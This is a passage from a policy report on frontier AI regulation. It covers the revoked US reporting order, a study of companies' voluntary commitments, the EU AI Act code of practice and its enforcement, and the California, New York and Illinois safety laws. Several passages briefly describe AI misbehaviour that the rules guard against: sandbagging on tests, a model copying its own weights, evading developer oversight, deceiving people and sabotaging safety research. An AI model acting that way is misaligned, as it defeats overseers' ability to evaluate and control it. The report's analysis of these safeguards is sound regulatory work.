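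Critics also said that there was no emergency, a point Senator Mike Rounds made in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, added that AI would not go away, so the new powers had no natural end. The administration replied that the threat to national security justified using the Act. The Act's definition of national defence is also broad. It includes homeland security, energy production and space, and Nicastro (2024) told another House committee that Congress had widened it over the years. The power the bureau quoted covers information "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act and does not require a declared emergency. Mace was right, though, that the order set no end date.

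It is less clear whether the government could ask about every kind of danger. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told the hearing that the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Commerce Department gave four reasons for its questions. It said makers of military equipment already used AI, so the government had to know whether enough suitable models would be available, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who used such models, for example to develop weapons.

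The first three reasons fit the Act well. Only the fourth supports the questions about biological weapons and self-replication, and it would also justify surveillance of almost any technology an enemy might use. A court might well have accepted a single survey but doubted a permanent system of quarterly safety reports, especially once judges stopped deferring to agencies on unclear statutes. The modest cost would have helped the government under the major questions doctrine. No court settled the matter before the order ended.

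Mace also cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that a government list of computing clusters would give foreign hackers a list of targets. The department promised to keep the reports confidential, as the Act requires, but a promise not to disclose them doesn't protect them from hackers.

The 2023 order stretched the Act for a mild purpose, which made it easier for a later administration to try a more forceful one. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that in early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain unrestricted military use of Anthropic's AI. Lawfare thinks the threat probably referred to Title I, the Act's main power to compel companies, and calls this an enormous escalation from the power to collect information. It adds that the 2023 order made it harder for Anthropic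 to claim that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all.

### The end of the reporting duty

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report less than a year after the bureau's first survey. According to PPC Land, his administration called the order's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they imposed needless government control over AI development.

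Congress had not voted to create the reporting requirement, so the president could end it without a vote. The Commerce Department did not propose a rule to give the requirement a firmer basis until more than ten months after the order, and the comment period closed less than a month before the 2024 election. A final rule would have delayed the reversal, because the department would normally have had to take public comment again before repealing it, but an administration opposed to the rule could still have removed it.

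The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a future president could use it to restore the reporting duty just as quickly, provided Congress keeps renewing the Act. Congress has done so many times, and the extension in force when Lawfare wrote ran through September 2026. The review of unreleased models in President Trump's June 2026 order, by contrast, is voluntary.

### How companies scored on their commitments

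President Trump's revocation of the order did not change the 2023 commitments, which had never depended on it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well all sixteen signatories had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company keeps them in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

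A company received one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The researchers used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and all four authors discussed any disagreements.

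The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. They would have agreed on about half if they had awarded points at random at the study's overall rate. Wang and colleagues still call the agreement substantial, and they blame much of the disagreement on the vagueness of the commitments.

The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied widely:

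| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The 92% average is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. Anthropic got all four of its points this way. Without the commitment on audio and image models, the overall average falls to about 47%. The eight companies that made such models still averaged 83.9% on it, higher than the average for any other commitment.

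Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming across all the listed risks. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market them.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They also report that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for everyone else. This largely repeats the first finding, because the six members are the July signatories without Inflection.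 The researchers also counted membership as evidence of information sharing, but this affected at most two of the 30 indicators, so it can explain less than seven percentage points of the nearly 34-point gap.

Security of model weights had the lowest score. The study's abstract reports an average of 17%, with eleven companies at zero, but its results report 22.9%. The difference is due to Palantir. The text lists it among the companies with no points, but the score sheet gives it all three indicators. The study's other averages match the score sheet, so 22.9% is probably the intended figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one.

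Some of the zero scores may reflect how the commitment was written more than how the company behaved, because several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write separate commitments for different kinds of company, state what evidence would show that a company had kept each one, and require public progress reports, perhaps six months after signing.

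Because the researchers scored companies on what they disclosed, a company that does a great deal but publishes little can score the same as one that does nothing. The signatories had promised to publish evidence only under the sixth commitment. The scores also don't show whether a company's practice falls short of its documents. Nor do they show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers had no comparable scores from before July 2023. Companies did not lose points for contradictory conduct. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study appeared in August 2025 but describes the public record at the end of 2024, so its scores don't show what the companies do now.

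These limits matter most for model weights, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company met every indicator for weight security, so others could probably disclose more without much risk. Section 4.2 had required the largest developers to report to the government, but not to the public, how they protected their weights. That requirement ended seven months before the study appeared.

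## The European Union: a code of practice backed by the AI Act

The Biden administration started with company promises and later based a reporting order on some of them, whereas the European Union started with a law. The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places short, general duties on the developers of the most capable models. Independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. The code was published on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Removing the duties would take a vote of the EU's legislature, so they are much harder to cancel than a presidential order.

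### The duties in the Act

Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them. It requires developers to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

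Article 55 adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread through products that depend on the model. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The article sets no test scores, security specifications or deadlines in days.

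Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this class. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, if the model's abilities or number of users suggest a similar impact.

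The duties apply to models on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this includes models that developers build into their own commercial products, and the exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear when the duties begin for a model still in testing, which matters because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

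### The code's safety procedure

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright deal with Article 53, and its safety and security chapter deals with Article 55. In the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's general duties into ten commitments. A developer first writes a safety framework, which must estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. The developer also decides who is responsible for the risks. The code's preferred arrangement includes an executive who monitors risk and has no role in research or product development.

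Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the risks. Every developer must consider four:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
- loss of control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks, such as those to infrastructure or elections, and describe how each could lead to harm. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, one scenario might be a criminal group using it to shut down hospitals.

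The developer then analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. In the hospital example, they would need the tools a skilled criminal group would have and, where appropriate, a version of the model with few or no safeguards. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Gladstone had raised this concern in 2024. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

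Outside evaluators must normally take part as well. A developer that searches early but finds nobody qualified can do without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. Developers can also skip outside evaluators for a model no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the code can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

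Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why the risk is acceptable. It adds a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the model improves later. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting access, and repeat the analysis before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, or recall one already in use.

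This is the code's most important commitment but also its weakest, because the code sets no maximum probability of harm. Two developers could follow the procedure and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can question a developer's reasoning but has no common limit to judge it against.

The code lets developers choose their safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

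The code is more specific about security for model weights, and far more precise than the 2023 White House commitment on them. At a minimum, the developer must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group of about ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access. "Insiders" includes the model, which might try to copy its own weights. The developer must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and check at least every six months who has access, but it can replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. The minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, so a developer must plan for them only if it expects them to attack. The security measures also don't apply to a model weaker than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little.

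The developer then sends the AI Office a model report. It must justify the decision to proceed and state what would make that justification invalid. It also includes plans for developing the model over the next six months and the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Unlike a licensing system, the code doesn't require the Office to approve the report before release.

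After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and gives outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The time limit for reporting a serious incident starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. For a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the one at Hugging Face, the limit is five days. The code specifies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a developer not to report.

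| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's final approval, which must come at least two weeks before release |
| Model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts an interim report |
| Updated model report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
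| First incident report | Within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm |
| Further incident reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolution |

### Why developers have reason to follow a voluntary code

Signing the code is voluntary, but every developer of a model with systemic risk has to comply with Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means.

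If the AI Office doubts that a signatory tested its model properly for cyberattacks, the signatory can show that it followed the code's steps, and the Office can check its records against them. A developer that has not signed has the same legal duties but no agreed way to prove that it has met them, so it must explain its own method and persuade the Commission that it satisfies Article 55.

Signing the code doesn't give a developer immunity. Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could accept that a developer took every step in the code and still find its security inadequate under the Act.

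A *harmonised standard*, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request, would give developers more protection. Under Article 55 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*), a developer that complies with such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means it is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers unless the Commission shows otherwise. Developers may rely on the code only until such a standard is available.

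The code also affects fines, because the Commission must take a developer's commitments under it into account when setting the amount. The Act doesn't specify how much these commitments count. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission can't fine a signatory just for breaking the code; it must find a breach of the Act. But a signatory that ignores the code loses its simplest way to prove compliance.

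### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Many of the others are small companies that the safety chapter probably doesn't affect, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. OpenAI called the code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral signed even though it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years.

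xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said at the time that the copyright provisions overreached and that other requirements would harm innovation. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek don't appear on the Commission's list of signatories either. All four companies still have to comply with the Act for any general-purpose model they put on the EU market.

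### The Commission's powers and the maximum fine

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can begin by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the source code, the model weights and access to the servers that host the model for these evaluations, up to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the evaluators are testing. These powers address the main weakness of the model reports, which is that developers write them.

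Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission issue urgent orders before formal proceedings begin, including an order that keeps a model off the market. The Commission needs initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This comes close to a power to halt a release, but a developer might challenge it in court. The regulation is based on two articles of the Act that cover detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and a ban on release arguably goes beyond what those articles allow.

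The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for a fine: breaching the Act's relevant provisions, failing to answer a request properly, failing to take a measure under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion:

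0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

By comparison, California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed part of the EU maximum is higher than the percentage part, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its turnover, though Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate. Using the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If the developer in the example had doubled its turnover in a year, the maximum would be only €300 million until that year ended. The 7% maximum in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* applies to other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited uses of AI.

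Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year (*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could do more damage than a single fine. This is plausible for a company that depends on one leading model.

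The Commission also accepts anonymous reports from a developer's employees and contractors, and complaints from companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. The complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties of model developers.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before disclosing them publicly. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's new powers began, its officials said they were in contact with both companies and would consider a formal follow-up.

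The first formal information requests went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

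One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not at first say who received the requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that in October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

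The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The word "simple" could mislead a recipient, because a developer that fails to answer an Article 91 request can face a fine. Under the separate rules for requests about AI systems, a company may legally ignore a simple request, according to Mondaq.

By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are specific enough to test whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

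By early December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, an evaluation under Article 92 or a fine for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. Its investigation of X, opened in January 2026 over sexualised images from the Grok chatbot, is under a different law, the Digital Services Act.

### Objections from industry and safety groups

Meta's complaint that the code exceeds the Act has some basis. Article 55 doesn't mention six-monthly reports or free access for outside researchers. The code also relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", whose meaning will change as the field develops. A signatory accepts these detailed commitments with no guarantee that the Commission will find them sufficient.

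The Commission can reply that the code is voluntary, but this is only partly convincing because companies that refuse to use it can expect closer scrutiny. Virkkunen also said in 2025 that stakeholders had helped design the code and that it matched their needs. Meta's refusal doesn't solve its problem with legal uncertainty, because it must now defend its own method under the same general wording.

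Companies also argued that the rules would slow innovation, and the US administration criticised the code. The EU rejected the two-year delay that Mistral and others wanted in 2025, but amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those in regulated products. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. This suggests that the EU was more willing to compromise on rules for the uses of AI than on rules for the most capable models.

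Safety groups worry instead that the Commission will not use its powers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, to impose fines or remove models from the market. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI safety.

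Three months is a short time to complete a case against a large company, so the lack of fines is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, including their compute use and test results, and this complaint is harder to answer. The Commission now has the legal right to check these reports, but it also needs people who can run difficult tests on unfamiliar models.

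The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. The Commission must first consider their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months, which could rule out some of the people who know the models best.

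## California, New York and Illinois: from expert advice to statute

The EU passed its law first and then asked experts to fill in the details. California's legislature also began with a bill, but the governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. California then enacted part of that advice as SB 53, the first American statute on frontier models, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares the three laws and finds that they all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

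### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have had to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. A company that published its model weights would therefore not have had to disable copies running on other people's machines.

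The bill went further than any American law passed since. It would have required annual outside audits and prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could therefore have argued in court that a company should not have released a model at all.

OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, calling the dangers "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (California Governor's Office, 2024).

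SB 53 kept the compute threshold despite that objection and mainly changed the duties. It has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audits, no ban on releasing dangerous models and no special liability for the harm they cause. The Carnegie Endowment observed the same shift from liability to transparency in the New York and Michigan bills and attributed it partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

### What the experts recommended

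After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, three months after a public draft. The report advised the state to require companies to disclose more and to create ways for outsiders to check those disclosures, but it took no position on any particular bill.

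The experts called this "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices because they know most about their models, but it also needs independent evidence that the practices exist and work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as an answer to an evidence dilemma. Legislators may fix bad rules in place if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law produces evidence for later rules. Cuéllar co-wrote both reports, so the later one is a sympathetic account of the idea.

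SB 53 was already before the legislature when the working group reported, and Wiener amended it to follow the advice. The statute's opening findings cite the group's "sound principles". The table compares the group's main recommendations with the text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

| The experts' recommendation | What SB 53 enacted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
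| Publish safety and security practices and test results | Public safety frameworks, and a transparency report for each new model | Disclosure of how developers obtain data and of a model's effects after release |
| Encourage outside assessment, and protect researchers who probe models in good faith | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Any duty to use them, and any legal protection for the researchers |
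| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on the risk of serious incidents | Contractors and most other staff |
| Create a system for reporting harmful events | Compulsory reports from developers, and a channel for the public | Most incidents that cause no death or injury |
| Adapt thresholds as the technology changes | Yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology | Power to change a threshold without a new law |

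California adopted most of the advice on disclosure but little of the advice on verification. Some of the weakening came after July 2025. Under that month's version, according to a California State Assembly analysis, incident reports would have gone to the attorney general, who could also have redefined "large developer" by regulation. The final law sends the reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with fires and earthquakes, and leaves the definitions to the legislature. It also drops the mandatory audits that legislators added in July. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. However, the final law broadens the definition of a catastrophe. The July text set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowers the human toll to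 50 people killed or seriously injured.

### How SB 53 works

The law applies to a *frontier developer*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

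| Duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Transparency report for each new model | Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send summaries of any assessments to the Office of Emergency Services |
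| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Banned where they concern catastrophic risk | Also banned where they concern the framework |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row shows a gap in enforcement. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) and the law firm O'Melveny both describe the penalty clause as applying only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold but earned little would be legally required to report a fatal incident, but it would face no fine under the act for failing to do so, and the state would need another law to punish it.

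Every framework must cover ten subjects. These include the usual capability levels and safeguards, as well as the developer's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the developer's oversight. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident involving a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

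Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so the redacted passages would still exist if the attorney general sued.

The transparency report is due by the time a developer *deploys* a model, meaning makes it available for outsiders to use. A company may never have to produce one for a model it keeps for its own researchers. The law covers such models through the summaries of internal risks, which are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. These summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence and, like incident reports and warnings from staff, are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents,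 and the attorney general must publish one on the warnings.

A protected employee can sue a developer that punishes them for disclosing a catastrophic risk, whereas only the attorney general can sue over the other duties. The protection covers staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing this group and weakening the safeguards. The criticism is fair, because an engineer on a product team might be the first to notice that colleagues had switched off a monitoring system. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not warnings about a danger that breaks no rule.

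### A promise the developer writes for itself

California's SB 53 works mainly by requiring each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The developer, rather than the state, sets the safety standard, and the law then holds the developer to it.

Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws until outside hackers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. If the company releases such a model without that test, it has failed to comply with its framework. If it also announces that it has followed the framework, it has made a false statement about compliance, which is a separate violation. The law excuses a false statement that the company made reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to run the test, even if the company honestly forgot.

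Consumer-protection law already allowed regulators to pursue companies for deceptive promises, as the debate over the 2023 White House commitments showed. A company could reduce that risk by promising less or saying nothing. Under SB 53, companies can no longer say nothing, and the attorney general can act on a broken promise without showing that it misled anyone.

The law still lets companies promise less. If the company in the example had written that it "considers external testing where appropriate", it could have released the model untested and complied in full. Precise frameworks create legal exposure that vague ones almost entirely avoid, so the law appears to reward the companies that commit to the least. A company can also weaken its framework later. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could change a rule and release a model before explaining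 the change.

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned this problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The company's framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

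OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model has high cyber ability and can also work alone for long periods.

Both readings may be honest, but a company that interprets its own rule in the document announcing a release is judging its own compliance. If a court accepted every such clarification, the duty to comply would mean little. A court would more likely start with the text in force on the day of release and ask whether the company's reading was reasonable. No court has considered the question, because the attorney general has not announced a case over the allegation.

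Several things limit what a company gains by writing a vague framework. The framework must address all ten subjects, so a company can't leave out an awkward one. Journalists, customers and rivals can compare the documents side by side. The EU's code calls for measurable risk levels, and a signatory that gives precise limits there would find it awkward to publish vaguer ones in California. The maximum fine of $1 million is also too small to justify much effort to avoid it, since it is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large class and far less for the leading developers. But the small fine also makes the law a weaker deterrent, because delaying a release could easily cost a company more.

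Companies have other reasons to retreat from their safety commitments, and KQED reports a warning from the Future of Life Institute that many developers are quietly doing so. SB 53 makes such a retreat visible but can't prevent it. AEI still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow and because transparency holds developers to their own commitments. This argument is persuasive for safeguards against new abilities, where nobody yet knows what works, but less so for the protection of model weights, where the EU code shows that regulators can write a concrete minimum.

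### What New York and Illinois add

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December. In the meantime, Leading the Future, a campaign fund with over $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, began a multimillion-dollar effort to defeat the bill's author, Assembly member Alex Bores, in his next election. The fund argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The version that Hochul agreed to sign follows SB 53 closely and drops the ban on releasing high-risk models.

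New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still differs from California's in two useful ways besides its 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, three times the maximum for a first one.

Registration addresses a practical weakness in SB 53. Few developers publish their compute figures, so California can't easily tell which companies the law covers. A company that sends nothing to the Office of Emergency Services may have had no incidents, may have ignored the law, or may believe its models fall below the threshold. A register gives the supervisor a list to check against, and failing to register is a violation that is easy to prove.

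Illinois's SB 315, by State Representative Daniel Didech, is the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). From 2028, large developers must commission an independent audit every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
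| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Every year from 2028 |

An audit would help most in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project had only OpenAI's published documents, so it could say only that the safeguards did not appear to exist. An auditor inside the company could have checked whether they did. But an audit can't fix a weak framework, because if a company's promise is vague, an auditor will accurately report that the company kept it. Illinois has improved how frameworks are checked but lets developers decide what to put in them.

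A national developer will probably meet the strictest version of each duty everywhere, because it would gain little from preparing a separate framework for each state. The Illinois audit requirement could therefore affect what developers do in California before California requires an audit. It also gives companies a reason to ask Congress for a single federal law that overrides all three state laws. SB 53 allows for a milder outcome, in which the Office of Emergency Services accepts compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule in place of its own.

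### California's bills on auditors

Mandatory audits need auditors the public has reason to trust, but the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. California took up this problem in September 2026 with two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813.

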